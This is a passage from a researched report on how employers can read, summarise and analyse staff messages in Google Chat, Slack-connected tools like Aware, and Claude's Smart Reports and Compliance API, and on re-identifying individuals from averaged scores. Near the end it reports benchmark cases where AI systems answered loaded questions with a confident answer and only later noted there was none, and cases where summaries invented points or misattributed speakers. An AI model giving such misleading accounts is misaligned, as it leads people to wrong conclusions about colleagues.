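Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes the same permission limit for its assistant, Gemini, across Gmail, Chat, the calendar and stored files. Within that limit, according to Google, Gemini can summarise DMs, group messages, threads and spaces (Google's name for channels), whether or not the user has read them. It cannot summarise messages with apps or conversations that have history turned off. Collab365's *Google moves Gemini into Chat and retires the side panel* reports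 that Google began introducing a new version, Ask Gemini, on 26 August 2026 to replace an older side panel. At first, it was available only in English and on certain plans, including Business Standard, Business Plus and the two main Enterprise plans.

Ask Gemini can catch users up on a topic or run a "Deep Research" task that combines their chat messages with email, files and the web and writes a report in Google Docs. Google also describes a reusable instruction for turning recent conversation in a space into a structured status update. A manager without any administrative role could ask for a report on a space that their whole team uses.

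Administrators can limit which sources Gemini searches. If they switch off a source, Gemini no longer searches it on its own, but a user can still direct it to a particular item there. The separate Gemini app has a stricter default. Google (2026) announced in February that the app's connection to Chat would be off until an administrator enabled it for a department or group.

### Searching other people's messages with Vault

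Administrators and legal staff can use Vault to read conversations they don't belong to. They can search, preserve and export DMs and messages in spaces, as long as history was on when people sent them.

Google includes Vault with Business Plus, Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus, all Education editions, two Frontline editions and some Essentials plans. Companies on other plans may be able to buy it as an add-on. Employees need a licence for Vault to cover their data, and since November 2025 the administrators who use it have needed one too. Google's *Vault license FAQ* explains that a search can still return messages from an unlicensed user if they were sent to a licensed one. If Owen had a licence and Ruth did not, a search could still return her DM to him.

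To search, a person needs the right privilege as well as the licence. Google's *Set up Vault privileges* says that the "Manage Searches" privilege lets someone search and read the results, and that creating an export also requires the "Manage Exports" privilege. The employer can restrict each privilege to one part of the company. For example, a human resources officer could have access only to the sales department's messages.

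An investigator using Google Vault can search up to 5,000 named accounts at once, or a department with fewer than 5,000 members. By default, Vault searches only DMs and some older group chats, but the investigator can add spaces. Google does not allow a single search of every space or of the top-level unit containing the whole organisation. These limits make a company-wide search more awkward, but an investigator could still search one department at a time.

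Suppose an investigator searches Owen's account for "Martin". Vault returns Ruth's DM and everything else in the same conversation from 12 hours before it to 12 hours after, whereas Teams shows reviewers a fixed number of messages around a match. If Ruth had told Owen about a medical appointment that morning, the investigator would see that too, and the export would include it.

Google's guides to Vault describe searches, previews and exports, but no AI summary. An employer that wanted one would have to give the exported files to a language model. Vault deletes its copy of an export after 15 days, but this does not affect downloaded copies.

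Vault also keeps an uneditable log of searches, exports and changes to retention rules, which makes it harder for an investigator to hide an improper search. Only people with a Vault privilege can read the log, so Ruth could not check whether anyone had searched for her name.

### History and retention

The history setting affects what Vault can find more than anything else. With history off, Google Chat deletes messages after 24 hours, Vault can't search, hold or retain them, and Gemini can't summarise the conversation. The administrator sets the default for the organisation or a department and decides whether users may change it. If Ruth's employer allows it, she could turn history off before complaining to Owen. But in spaces, according to Google's *Set a space history option for users*, a change applies only to new messages, so turning history off afterwards would not remove messages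 she had already sent.

History-off messages are not completely private from the employer, even before they are deleted. Google warned in 2024 guidance that the setting does not hide them from scans for sensitive data or abuse. Owen could also take a screenshot.

When history is on, retention rules determine how long a message lasts. Vault doesn't preserve anything until the employer sets a rule or a legal hold. Different rules can apply to the two people in a DM. If Ruth's department deletes DMs after seven days and Owen's keeps them forever, Ruth will no longer see the conversation after a week, but Owen will. A later Vault search may find her message in Owen's account but not in hers. A legal hold overrides the ordinary rules. If Ruth deleted the DM while her account was on hold, it would disappear from her screen but remain available in Vault.

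Some companies can also read individual Chat messages with a security tool described in Google's *Use the investigation tool to view sensitive content*, for instance to check whether an alert about leaked data was genuine. The tool comes with Enterprise Plus, Frontline Plus and two Education editions. A super administrator, who has the highest level of control, must first allow it, and each person using it needs a special privilege. According to Google's *Investigate Chat messages to moderate content and protect your data*, an administrator may have to type a business reason before opening a message that someone has reported. This creates a record, although a vague reason might be enough.

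Administrators can see some chat activity without opening any messages. Google's *Chat log events* describes records that show when a user starts a DM or creates a space. Such a record could show that Ruth started a conversation on the afternoon Martin blamed her team, but not what she wrote.

### The two platforms compared

| | Microsoft Teams | Google Chat |
|---|---|---|
| What the user's assistant can draw on | Content the user can view | Content the user can view |
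| Main tools for reading other people's DMs | eDiscovery and Communication Compliance | Vault and, on some plans, the security investigation tool |
| Usual plans for those tools | E3 for basic eDiscovery; E5 or an add-on for the rest | Business Plus and above for Vault; Enterprise Plus for the investigation tool |
| AI summaries for investigators | Evidence in an eDiscovery case; single flagged messages of 100 to 15,000 words | None described for Vault |
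| Context around a match | 5 messages on each side, or up to 20 (Communication Compliance) | 12 hours on each side (Vault) |
| How long the data lasts | Copies of flagged messages last one year by default | History-off messages last 24 hours; retention rules and holds govern the rest |

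## How do outside analysis tools turn chat archives into reports for managers?

Slack's exports, Microsoft's compliance tools and Google Vault let investigators read employees' messages, but they don't give managers regular reports on what staff are worried about. Outside companies sell such reports, and one of the best known is Aware, founded in Columbus, Ohio, in 2017. Its software copies messages from Slack, Teams and similar systems, scores them, and turns the results into charts, alerts and written summaries.

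### What CNBC reported in 2024

Aware came to public attention in February 2024, when the American broadcaster CNBC named some of its customers. According to Fast Company's account of the story, they included Walmart, Delta, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks. HR Grapevine's *Starbucks, Walmart, & AstraZeneca all using AI to monitor employee messaging* (2024) adds AstraZeneca and Nestlé. The list doesn't show how each company used the software. Uses could range from spotting harassment to measuring how staff reacted to a new policy.

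Aware's chief executive, Jeff Schumann, said the company's analytics product reported on groups. "It won't have names of people, to protect the privacy," he said, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *AI monitoring employees for ‘thought crimes’ in apps like Slack and Zoom*. A client might learn, for example, that workers over 40 in one part of the United States disliked a policy because of its cost. His assurance didn't cover Aware's investigation product, which is used to find particular messages and the people who wrote them. The datasheet for that product lists searches by keyword, user or group (Mimecast, 2024).

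Amba Kak warned in comments to CNBC about a chilling effect, and leaving names off a chart doesn't fully address that concern. People who know that software scores every message may hold back even if nobody links the scores to them.

Mimecast, an email security company, bought Aware in August 2024 and promised to keep supporting its customers. The CNBC list therefore shows who used Aware before the sale, and some of those companies may have left since. Mimecast has built the technology into a wider suite. According to Mimecast's *Find your needle in the haystack*, the suite takes in email, Teams, Slack Enterprise, Google Chat and several other sources. Since July 2026, Mimecast has sold the suite in three plans. The cheapest covers archiving and searches, the middle one adds continuous monitoring, and only the top plan includes Spotlight, the analytics product Schumann described.

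### From a message to a report

If Ruth's employer is on Slack's Enterprise plan and has connected it to Aware, her DM to Owen would reach Aware through the Discovery API, which Slack permits only for security and compliance. Aware converts messages from different systems into one format and stores them in an archive where nobody can edit them. The archive also includes edited and deleted messages, according to Mimecast's *Aware 2.0*, so if Ruth deleted her complaint, an investigator might still find it.

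The employer decides how long Aware keeps its copy. Carahsoft's *Mimecast Solutions for the Public Sector*, a reseller's list of features, describes rules that can remove messages from the chat system, from Aware or from both. A company could therefore delete DMs from Slack after 90 days and keep them in Aware for years. Collection can also include old messages. Holland's *Mimecast Governance, Compliance & Insights (GCI)* describes recovering years of old posts from Workvivo, a social network for staff, and Mimecast offers a similar scan of old Teams messages.

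Models then label each message. The labels include five grades of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and "toxic speech", which covers inappropriate, offensive and hateful language. Ruth's DM would probably be labeled negative but not toxic. Other models detect passwords or computer code, and an optional feature extracts text from screenshots.

Next, the software groups the labels by channel, topic, department or office. It can look up each person's office in the company's Microsoft directory, so a report can compare Cincinnati with Tampa even if staff in the two cities use all the same channels.

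Spotlight presents the results as daily scores for sentiment and for "health", Mimecast's word for the absence of toxic speech. It scores both private and public groups. The software learns what is usual for each organisation and, according to Mimecast, treats scores from 25 to 75 as standard. A score of 50 means the mood is normal for that company, so a company whose staff have been miserable for years could still score 50.

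Alerts come from a separate product, Signal, which applies logical rules to each message. Mimecast suggests this one for catching home addresses:

alert = US postcode AND street word AND NOT web link

A street word is a term such as "Avenue". The last condition stops the rule from matching web addresses that contain the other two.

Managers and investigators can also use a feature called Ask to type a question about a set of messages. A language model writes an answer and lists the messages it used. In Mimecast's *Aware*, Ask leaves DMs out of Spotlight's custom reports, but in Search & Discover, the investigation product, it uses every source included in the search, which can include Slack DMs. An investigator with the right access could therefore ask "What are my employees upset about?" and get an answer based partly on Ruth's DM, which Slackbot would use only to answer Ruth or Owen.

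Such an answer may be based on very few messages. A customer complained in a comment on Mimecast's help page that Ask had checked only 20 messages in a set of 10,000 emails. The reply was that it couldn't yet check more because the email version was still in testing. Ask is out of testing for chat, and it shows how many messages each answer is based on, so a manager who receives a summary can ask for that number.

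### Who sees the names

Aware has controls that employers can use to protect staff. It hides usernames by default where it displays messages, and an employer can give a manager a Spotlight account that shows only aggregate reports. In April 2026, Mimecast added a permission that lets administrators manage rules and exports without being able to read the messages.

But Spotlight's custom reports can include a ranking of individuals, "Top Content Authors," by number of messages. The user can export this ranking, and Mimecast's instructions don't specify whether it hides names. A user can also open the public messages behind an unusual change in sentiment. Schumann's 2024 description may still fit the main dashboard, but it may not fit every report the product can make.

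Many legal search tools are designed for searches that start with a named person, but Mimecast's *Your collaboration data has a compliance problem* advertises searches that start with a word or topic and then find the people involved. With Mimecast, investigators can also export as much of the surrounding conversation as they choose, whereas Vault exports at most 12 hours on each side of a match.

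### Why employers buy these tools

Financial firms commonly have a legal duty to preserve and supervise business communications, and vendors such as Arctera build products around it. The duty protects people outside the firm. If a broker misleads a client in a chat, an archive that the broker can't alter may be the client's best evidence. Archives also help employees who exercise a legal right to see the personal data their employer holds, because the company has to find their messages before it can hand them over. None of this requires sentiment analysis, so an employer that bought an archive to satisfy a regulator would need another reason to run it.

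To detect leaks and harassment, the software has to examine what people write. Checking for leaks can be fairly unintrusive. A rule that looks for valid credit card numbers doesn't analyze anyone's opinions, and it can stop a customer's details from spreading before anyone reads the message.

Harassment is harder to detect, but detecting it could help employees more, especially when the culprit is their manager. Human Resources Director's *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (2026) names Smarsh and Global Relay among the vendors selling language models for this purpose. Christopher To of Rutgers University told the magazine that such a tool can follow a manager's behaviour over years and across many subordinates, including in messages nobody else sees. Ruth knows only how Martin treats her and a few colleagues. If he had blamed four previous teams in the same way,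 software could connect the cases even if each team knew only about its own.

To also pointed out that the software would miss anything said in person. If Martin blamed the team over lunch with the client, the archive would contain only Ruth's complaint about it. Blunt language between two people who trust each other can also look like abuse to an outsider. He recommends using the results to decide which cases a person should examine first. That seems right, and it would be a much narrower use than giving every manager a dashboard.

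The argument for measuring morale through chat starts with the weaknesses of surveys. People who are busy, cynical or afraid may not answer, and a yearly survey can't show that a reorganisation went badly last week. Chat already exists and takes no extra time from employees. Mimecast calls this "passive listening" and says it can show executives where morale is low and frustration high. A COVID-era brochure from Aware quotes a customer who valued it for avoiding needless work, because the company didn't want to launch "an entire communication plan if no one is actually talking about it".

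This is still the weakest of the cases. Unlike someone who fills in a survey, Ruth didn't write to Owen to inform her employer. An employer also can't tell from a falling score what caused it, as the specialists Green interviewed said. If it has to ask staff what went wrong anyway, it might do better to ask them first.

Measuring morale can also turn into finding the people who are unhappy. Among Mimecast's suggested Signal rules is one headed "Labor Relations", whose stated aim is to identify "Disgruntled Employees":

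alert = salary word AND (toxic speech OR negative sentiment)

Mimecast says the rule can show how hourly staff feel about their pay and help prevent burnout and conflict. A company-wide chart could do that, but an alert picks out a particular message, which leads to its author. In the United States, labour law protects concerted activity, which may include employees complaining to one another about pay, so the rule is risky for an employer to copy. It isn't on Mimecast's list of the rules customers use most. That list mainly covers passwords, card numbers and other sensitive data, though it also includes staff reactions to restructuring.

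### Asking employees instead

Culture Amp, a company known for staff surveys, launched a different kind of product, an AI tool called Enso, on 10 November 2026. Enso continuously gathers confidential feedback from employees and gives managers the results in Slack, Claude or ChatGPT. *Culture Amp launches Enso AI for managers in Slack* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Enso can ask follow-up questions when a team's mood and its progress on a project start to diverge, to find out whether the cause is workload, unclear direction or competing priorities. It then suggests actions for the manager to approve, such as a team meeting or an item for a one-to-one.

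If Enso asked Ruth about her workload, she would know that her employer wanted the answer, and she could mention the deadlines, leave out Martin, or not reply. She didn't have those choices when Aware copied a DM.

The difference may not last. Enso can use any data source that its customer, the employer, authorises. A rival, Workleap, has already begun adding "day-to-day Slack context" to its survey feedback, according to HRTech Cube's *Workleap Launches First-to-Market Agent to Support People Managers*. Employees who answer a question in one of these products would need to know whether it also uses other data.

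Confidential feedback can still indicate who wrote it. Culture Amp (2026) promises aggregated summaries that keep individual comments private, but aggregation has the same weaknesses for chat messages as for survey answers.

### How an average can reveal one person's score

Say Ruth is on a team of eight, and each person has a whole-number mood score from 1 (very unhappy) to 5 (very happy). The manager's report shows only the team's average, which is 3.0, so the eight scores add up to 24. Ruth then moves to another department. The other seven scores stay the same, and the next report shows an average of 3.29, so those scores add up to 23. The manager can subtract to find that Ruth's score was 1.

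Ruth's score = (8 × 3.0) − (7 × 3.29) = 24 − 23 = 1

Martin now knows that Ruth was as unhappy as the scale allows, although neither report contained anything about her alone. His calculation is correct only if the others' scores stayed the same. If one colleague had dropped from 3 to 2 between the two reports, Martin would calculate a score of 2 for Ruth and couldn't tell that it was wrong.

The usual safeguard is a minimum group size, below which the software shows no result. In Viva Insights, Microsoft's workplace analytics product, the default minimum is five people and employers can't lower it, according to Microsoft's *Privacy considerations for Viva Insights*. This would prevent Martin from seeing an average for Ruth alone, but he could still do the subtraction, because the groups of eight and seven are both above the minimum and the software would show both averages.

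A higher minimum helps small teams. Microsoft's *Sentiment and theme analysis in Viva Engage*, a guide to the company's staff social network, says that sentiment appears only for groups of at least 20 people, so Ruth's team would get no score at all. But subtraction can still reveal one person's score in a larger group. If 21 people average 3.0 and the 20 who remain after one leaves average 3.1, the totals are 63 and 62, so the score of the person who left is again 1.

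Aware scores a keyword only after at least ten mentions, but all ten may come from one person.

Comparing two reports can single out one person's contribution even when nobody has left the team. Aware lets users include or exclude people by labels such as location and department. If Ruth is the only team member based in Leeds, a manager could run one report on the whole team and another without Leeds, then subtract to see what Ruth added. The detailed groups that make these products useful, such as Schumann's example of workers over 40 in one region, also make such comparisons easier.

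Rounding the published averages helps less than one might expect:

| Averages rounded to | Eight people | Seven people | Ruth's possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decimal places | 3.00 | 3.29 | 1 |
| One decimal place | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Nearest half | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1 or 2 |
| Nearest whole number | 3 | 3 | Any from 1 to 5 |

Only the last row protects her, and by then the chart is too coarse to show most changes in a team's mood.

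A better rule would be to withhold any report whose group differs from that of an earlier report by only a few people. The employer could also fix the groups in advance so that managers couldn't build their own. Publishing quarterly rather than daily would also help, because it would give several people time to join or leave between reports.

Another approach is differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics. The software adds a random amount to each result, large enough that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the likelihood of any particular result. On a five-point scale, one person can add up to 5 to the total, so the random amount must be roughly that large. For 8,000 employees, an error of 5 changes the average by less than 0.001. For Ruth's team of eight, it changes the average by about 0.6, twice the movement Martin was looking at, so a small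 team's average is usually too imprecise to be useful once it is protected this way.

None of these measures stops the text of a written summary from identifying someone. If a report on 500 people quotes "I'm done covering for him", Owen will recognise the line, and Martin may recognise Ruth's way of talking. If the quotation came from a public channel, anyone in the company could search Slack for it and find the author. A paraphrase may still identify her. If Martin read "One employee felt that a manager had unfairly blamed the team to a client", he would know which team, which client and probably which week. To protect her, the employer would have to leave out any complaint that only a few people could have made, including some it most needs to hear.

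## Can employers get summaries of what staff type to AI assistants?

Employees now type to AI assistants as well as to one another. After complaining to Owen in a DM, Ruth might ask her company's AI assistant to help turn the complaint into a formal grievance. She would probably tell it more than she told Owen, because it would need dates and details to write the letter. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) lists grievances about a manager, health questions, holiday plans and job applications as examples of what people put into these tools, but gives no figures on how common they are.

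The employer pays for the AI assistant account and controls its data, much as it does with chat. Conversations with an assistant can still feel more private than a DM because no colleague takes part. Approved Slack exports already include conversations with Slackbot, and the companies that sell standalone assistants also give employers ways to study what staff type.

### How Smart Reports work

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, sells a feature called Smart Reports that uses Claude to analyse a team's conversations with it. The feature left beta testing on 28 October, according to Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026). It is available only with Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organisations.

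According to Anthropic's guide to the beta version, *Get started with smart reports*, the feature is off by default. Once an owner turns it on, owners, administrators and people with a suitable analytics role can run reports. Owners can also let team leads run reports on their own groups without making them administrators. So Martin, who has no special access on Slack, could get a report on how Ruth and her colleagues use Claude.

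Martin would choose a team, how far back to look (up to 28 days), and which products to include: ordinary chat, the programming tool Claude Code, or Claude Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks. He could also add his own questions. Claude would then read a sample of the team's transcripts, sort the sessions into workstreams (kinds of work, such as preparing client briefs) and work out what each workstream cost. Martin would get an email when the report was ready, a few hours later.

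The charts cover the whole team, but Martin can click through to individual conversations. Each workstream opens into a list of sessions ranked by cost, and each session is listed with its date, product, type of output and a one-paragraph summary. He can download the whole report, including these details.

Because Claude reads only a sample, it may miss any particular conversation. That is less comfort to someone who uses it every day. If Claude read one session in ten, chosen at random, and Ruth had 20 sessions in the period, it would probably read at least one of hers:

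chance of reading at least one = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Anthropic's guide doesn't give the real sampling rate. An engineer at Wix, a customer quoted in the announcement, said each of Wix's reports draws on tens of thousands of sessions, so the samples can be large.

Much of a report is useful for improving how Claude is set up rather than for monitoring staff. If dozens of sessions failed because nobody had connected Claude to the sales database, an administrator could see the pattern and connect it in minutes. Claude also looks for repeated tasks and suggests instructions the whole team could share.

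The more sensitive "Inefficiencies" section counts sessions that produced nothing usable, as well as personal or off-topic ones, and shows what they cost. InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026) reports that managers see only a total for personal sessions, with no summaries and no way to open them. Its headline suggests more than that, as it translates to "Claude will show managers when employees are distracted from work".

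### The two attribution switches

Smart Reports label each session "User" instead of showing a name. An owner can change this for the whole organisation with a setting called "Allow attribution to individual users", which is off by default. While it is off, nobody viewing a report can reveal names or session IDs. When it is on, names stay hidden until a viewer uses a control to reveal them, and the software logs each use.

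The second switch applies to a single report and lets the person sharing it choose whether recipients can reveal names too. It appears only if the owner has turned on the first switch. If Martin's director shared a report with him and left the second switch off, Martin would see "User" where the director could see Ruth's name.

Like Microsoft's audit log, the log of when managers reveal employees' names helps only if someone checks it. Anthropic's guide doesn't mention notifying those employees.

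Martin may not need the switch to identify Ruth. If only she handles the Leeds client, a paragraph about a session on the Leeds contract is enough. The guide mentions no minimum group size like the one in Microsoft's Viva Insights.

An owner could also compare a report with Claude's billing records. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* describes a spending file that lists people by email address, with the products and models they used. Suppose the company pays by usage and a smart report shows a Cowork session on 3 November. The owner could export that day's spending, and if Ruth was the only team member who used Cowork, the session must be hers. The log of reveals would not record this, because the owner identified her without revealing a name in the report.

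### What the restricted topics protect

Anthropic has put seven subjects off limits in Smart Reports, and employers can't turn the restriction off.

| Restricted topic | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Protected characteristics | Race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, gender identity, age, disability, immigration status |
| Health | Physical and mental health, pregnancy, medical leave, medication, therapy, substance use |
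| Union activity | Organising, collective bargaining, and co-workers' talk about pay or working conditions |
| Complaints and legal matters | Complaints of harassment or discrimination, reports by whistleblowers, and legally privileged material about the workplace |
| Political or religious views | No further detail |
| Personal life | Family, relationships, money, personal legal trouble and other matters outside work |
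| Sentiment about people | Feelings about a specific named person, or that person's morale |

Nobody can add a custom question on these restricted subjects, so Martin couldn't ask how Ruth feels about him. Benioff's question, "What are my employees upset about?", names nobody, so it's less clear whether the restriction covers it, though many honest answers would concern pay or working conditions. When Claude identifies a session as involving a restricted topic, it uses the session only for aggregate analysis and shows no summary of it.

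This list is better than what most employees would get if their employer wrote its own prompt. At least one item covers Ruth's draft grievance, because she is expressing feelings about a named person, and a second may cover it if she alleges harassment.

But the second protection depends on Claude recognising what a session is about. Before writing the grievance, Ruth might paste in six months of project emails and ask for a table of every deadline that moved and who announced each change. That looks like ordinary project work, so the summary might describe "a timeline of deadline changes on the client account", and Martin would have good reason to wonder why someone wanted one. Anthropic's guide gives no figures for how often Claude misses a restricted session.

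The guide is also unclear about what remains in the report when Claude does recognise a restricted topic. Anthropic specifies that personal conversations have no individual entries or names, but doesn't specify this for the other restricted topics. A session about a union or a harassment complaint might therefore still have an entry with the summary missing. If so, the missing summary would hint that the topic was restricted, and a manager might be able to identify the employee where the employer allows attribution.

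### What stops a manager using a report to judge someone

Anthropic tells customers that the reports "should not be used for evaluating individual performance or making employment decisions". The announcement repeats the point. The default settings support it by hiding names, so a manager can't easily rank people.

The rule is weaker once an owner has allowed names. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in effect since 12 November, doesn't mention Smart Reports, and its general rules on employment are looser than the guide's. Customers may use Claude to help evaluate, discipline or dismiss a worker if a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation reviews it and the worker learns that AI was involved.

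Even these conditions may not apply to Martin. The policy exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. If he read a summary of Ruth's sessions, decided that she was slow and marked her down in her appraisal, Claude would not have made any recommendation about her. His employer could argue that it did not owe her the review or the disclosure.

The policy used to protect employees less. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explained that the 2025 version applied safeguards for employment and other high-risk uses only where Claude's output reached consumers. The current version covers anyone who uses Claude to make a recommendation in these areas.

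Anthropic monitors use of its products for violations of the policy. It can warn a customer that commits one, or limit, suspend or end the customer's access. But Anthropic can't observe an appraisal meeting, which takes place outside Claude, and suspending the employer's account wouldn't restore Ruth's bonus.

Employers that give Claude other people's chat messages may face stricter limits than those that run Smart Reports. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans tracking a person's communications without consent, including by analysing data collected earlier. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could break both rules by uploading a Slack export and asking Claude to follow an employee's mood from week to week. The policy allows aggregated or anonymised analysis as long as it doesn't serve a banned purpose, so a summary of complaints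 across the whole company would be easier to defend.

### The criticism in November 2026

Wilkins (2026) made three main complaints in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, published on the technology site Futurism on 3 November. He doubted that hiding names would keep people anonymous, because others had used common language models to identify people in an earlier set of Anthropic's anonymised data. He objected that managers could sort work by cost and output to judge how efficient their staff seemed. He also attributed the feature to Anthropic's pursuit of corporate customers before it goes public, citing a report that they provide about 80% of its business.

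His first complaint is well founded, because even a one-paragraph summary can reveal a lot about a small team. His second is also fair, although he omits Anthropic's instruction not to use the reports this way. The headline exaggerates what the feature does, since by default managers see summaries without names.

Wilkins quotes no reply from Anthropic. Later that month, Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, reported Anthropic's view that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Anthropic was commenting on introducing AI in general, not responding to Wilkins.

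### Access to the full conversations

The phrase "Spy on your Claude chats" better describes Anthropic's compliance tools, which Wilkins doesn't discuss. According to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*, the Primary Owner of a Team or Enterprise account can request data exports that may include members' conversations. On Enterprise, the Primary Owner can also turn on the Compliance API, which lets other software collect the records, as Slack's Discovery API does.

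The Compliance API's activity feed shows who signed in, started a chat or uploaded a file, and when. The feed leaves out the text of prompts and answers, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. An employer with a more powerful access key can also retrieve that text, along with files and transcripts from Cowork and Claude Code. Each record from those two products includes the person's verified email address, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*.

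Anthropic describes the restricted topics as a guardrail for Smart Reports, and doesn't say in its descriptions of the Compliance API that they apply there too. Claude might therefore leave Ruth's grievance out of Martin's report while a compliance reviewer at the same company reads every draft of the grievance. Anthropic also lists outside eDiscovery and security products that can receive the conversations, and an employer could give the text to another model, as with a Slack export.

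| Route | What the employer gets | Claude plans | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage analytics | Counts and spending, with names in some lists, but no messages | Team and Enterprise | Owners; Enterprise administrators see all but spending |
| Smart Reports | Summaries of sampled sessions, with names hidden by default | Enterprise | Owners |
| Data export | Records that may include full conversations | Team and Enterprise | Primary Owner |
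| Compliance API | Full conversations and files, or only a log of activity | Enterprise | Primary Owner |

Claude's usage analytics, in the first row, include the members with the most chats, the biggest spenders on Claude Code and a leaderboard of programmers by lines of code. Anthropic's guide to these figures has no warning against using them to judge individuals, though a manager could do that much more easily with them than with a smart report. The figures can also mislead, because someone who needs 50 chats to finish a task ranks above someone who needs five.

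Ruth has some control over what remains. Deleting a Claude chat also deletes its messages and attached files, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*. The Compliance API still lists the chat, with a blank name and the time of deletion. But deleting it can't remove a copy that the employer has already collected. Some employers may also use what Anthropic calls inference hooks, which send a prompt to the employer's own security server so it can block the prompt before Claude answers. If Ruth's employer uses them, its server would receive her prompt before she could delete it.

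If an employee opens a separate account with a work email address, Anthropic may link it to the employer's account, according to terms of service archived by ConductAtlas. The employer's administrator may then be able to read what is in it. Anthropic promises to notify the employee before linking the account, unless the employer has already told the employee about the monitoring or is responsible for doing so.

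Microsoft and OpenAI keep similar records. Illingworth, citing Microsoft's documentation, reports that Microsoft's Purview audits every Copilot interaction and that copies of prompts and answers go into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. An investigator could therefore find Ruth's grievance in her mailbox even if she never sent it to anyone. OpenAI's documentation for employers describes logs that capture "Work user prompts and agent responses".

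### Whether anyone has lost a job over a prompt

Illingworth wrote on 30 September 2026 that no employer had been shown to have read what an employee typed into a company AI tool and disciplined them for it. Smart Reports became generally available four weeks later, so there has been little time for a case involving them to reach a court.

The closest case he describes concerns Teams messages. After one report of misuse at its Dundee contact centre, BT reviewed three months of messages and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won claims for unfair dismissal and were awarded £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers had approached the matter with "a completely closed mind". A single report can lead to a much wider search, and an employer could search a log of prompts just as easily.

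Illingworth also describes a woman who used ChatGPT to write her witness statement in a sexual harassment claim. Her opponents argued that her use of the tool counted against her, but nobody had searched her prompts.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that employers aren't looking. An employer that found a job application in someone's prompts could pass them over for promotion without disciplining them or giving a reason. Even a dismissed employee might never learn that their prompts had started the investigation if the employer relied on evidence it gathered afterwards.

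## How often are the summaries and flags wrong?

A manager who reads a summary instead of the messages usually can't tell what the model has changed. Suppose Ruth's team has a private channel with eight members. Martin posts that the client's report is now due on Friday. Ruth replies, "Brilliant, just what we needed." Owen writes that the client told him Monday would be fine, and asks whether Friday is definite. Priya says she thinks she can finish by Friday if somebody else does the testing, and Martin offers to do it. The other four members post nothing.

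A faithful summary might read: "Martin moved the deadline to Friday. Ruth replied, probably sarcastically, that it was just what they needed. Owen asked whether the date was definite, because the client had told him Monday would be fine. Priya thought she could finish by Friday if someone else did the testing, and Martin offered to do it. Four members didn't post."

A misleading summary might read: "The team is frustrated by constantly changing deadlines. Ruth welcomed the new date, but Priya questioned it and asked for overtime pay. Priya will finish by Friday."

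| Error | In the thread | In the misleading summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Nobody mentioned pay | Priya asked for overtime pay |
| Omission | Priya needed someone else to do the testing, and Martin offered | Priya will finish by Friday |
| Wrong speaker | Owen questioned the date | Priya questioned it |
| Lost sarcasm | Ruth was complaining | Ruth welcomed the date |
| A few complaints become a general mood | Two of eight people objected | The team is frustrated |

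Anyone in the channel would notice these mistakes, but a director outside it might conclude that Priya is difficult about money. If the report is late because Martin never did the testing, the director might also blame her for the delay.

### Tests on chat, meetings and conversations

No public study appears to have measured how often such errors occur in summaries written for administrators. The closest evidence comes from *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a Slack workspace with about 3,000 messages in 15 channels. In the simulation, people led research projects and AI agents acted as their assistants. People wrote about 35% of the messages and heavily rewrote another 35%. The researchers gave 140 tasks to 33 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Three people who hadn't helped build the test did the same tasks, with AI tools if they wanted them.

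| | Summaries (14 tasks) | Questions with no valid answer (48 tasks) | Finding the person who fits a description (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72% | 72% | 83% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 66% | 54% | 60% |
| People | 82% | 90% | 75% |

The summary scores measure how many required points each answer covered, so they are a better measure of missing information than of made-up information. Even the best system missed almost a quarter of the required points.

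The last column is closest to what a suspicious manager might ask. In one task, the systems had to find a team member who was letting others do the work. The researchers had edited the messages so that there was a right answer. The best systems scored higher than the people, but there were only 20 tasks, so one more correct answer adds five points. Those systems also failed about one task in six, which is a lot if someone's reputation depends on the answer.

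Some of the failures could easily happen in an office. A system asked who had contributed most to a project might name whoever had posted most, even if a quieter colleague had done the harder work. Some systems asked who had been unreliable searched for words like "irresponsible", found none and gave no answer, although one person had repeatedly declined tasks and missed deadlines.

Loaded questions also led to misleading answers. In 25% of the tasks with no valid answer, GPT 6 Astra gave a specific answer first and indicated only at the end that it was about something else. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 8%. If a director asked why staff were angry about a bonus scheme that nobody had mentioned, an answer like this could leave the director believing that staff were angry about it.

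Li and colleagues also found that systems scored about eight points higher on average when they could read the exported files directly instead of using Slack's search tools, though Claude Opus 5.5 gained only one point. Giving a model an export, which isn't subject to Slack's permission limit, may therefore also produce a more accurate report.

Most of the evidence on AI naming the wrong speaker comes from meetings. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, used software to question three AI assistants about 20 meeting transcripts and search for the kinds of question they answered badly. An answer failed if an automated grader gave it three or less out of five for accuracy or completeness. GPT-5.2-chat failed 5.2% of the time, GPT-4.1 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini 15.3%. The most common failure was an overconfident paraphrase (27%), followed by a claim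 about quantity that the transcript didn't justify (17%) and naming the wrong speaker (16%).

Those rates overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the software was looking for weaknesses. In a comparison on five transcripts, choosing the kinds of question at random produced failures in 2.9% of answers, against 7.1% for the targeted search. But small rates add up. If a manager asked 20 questions at the lower rate, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one bad answer would be:

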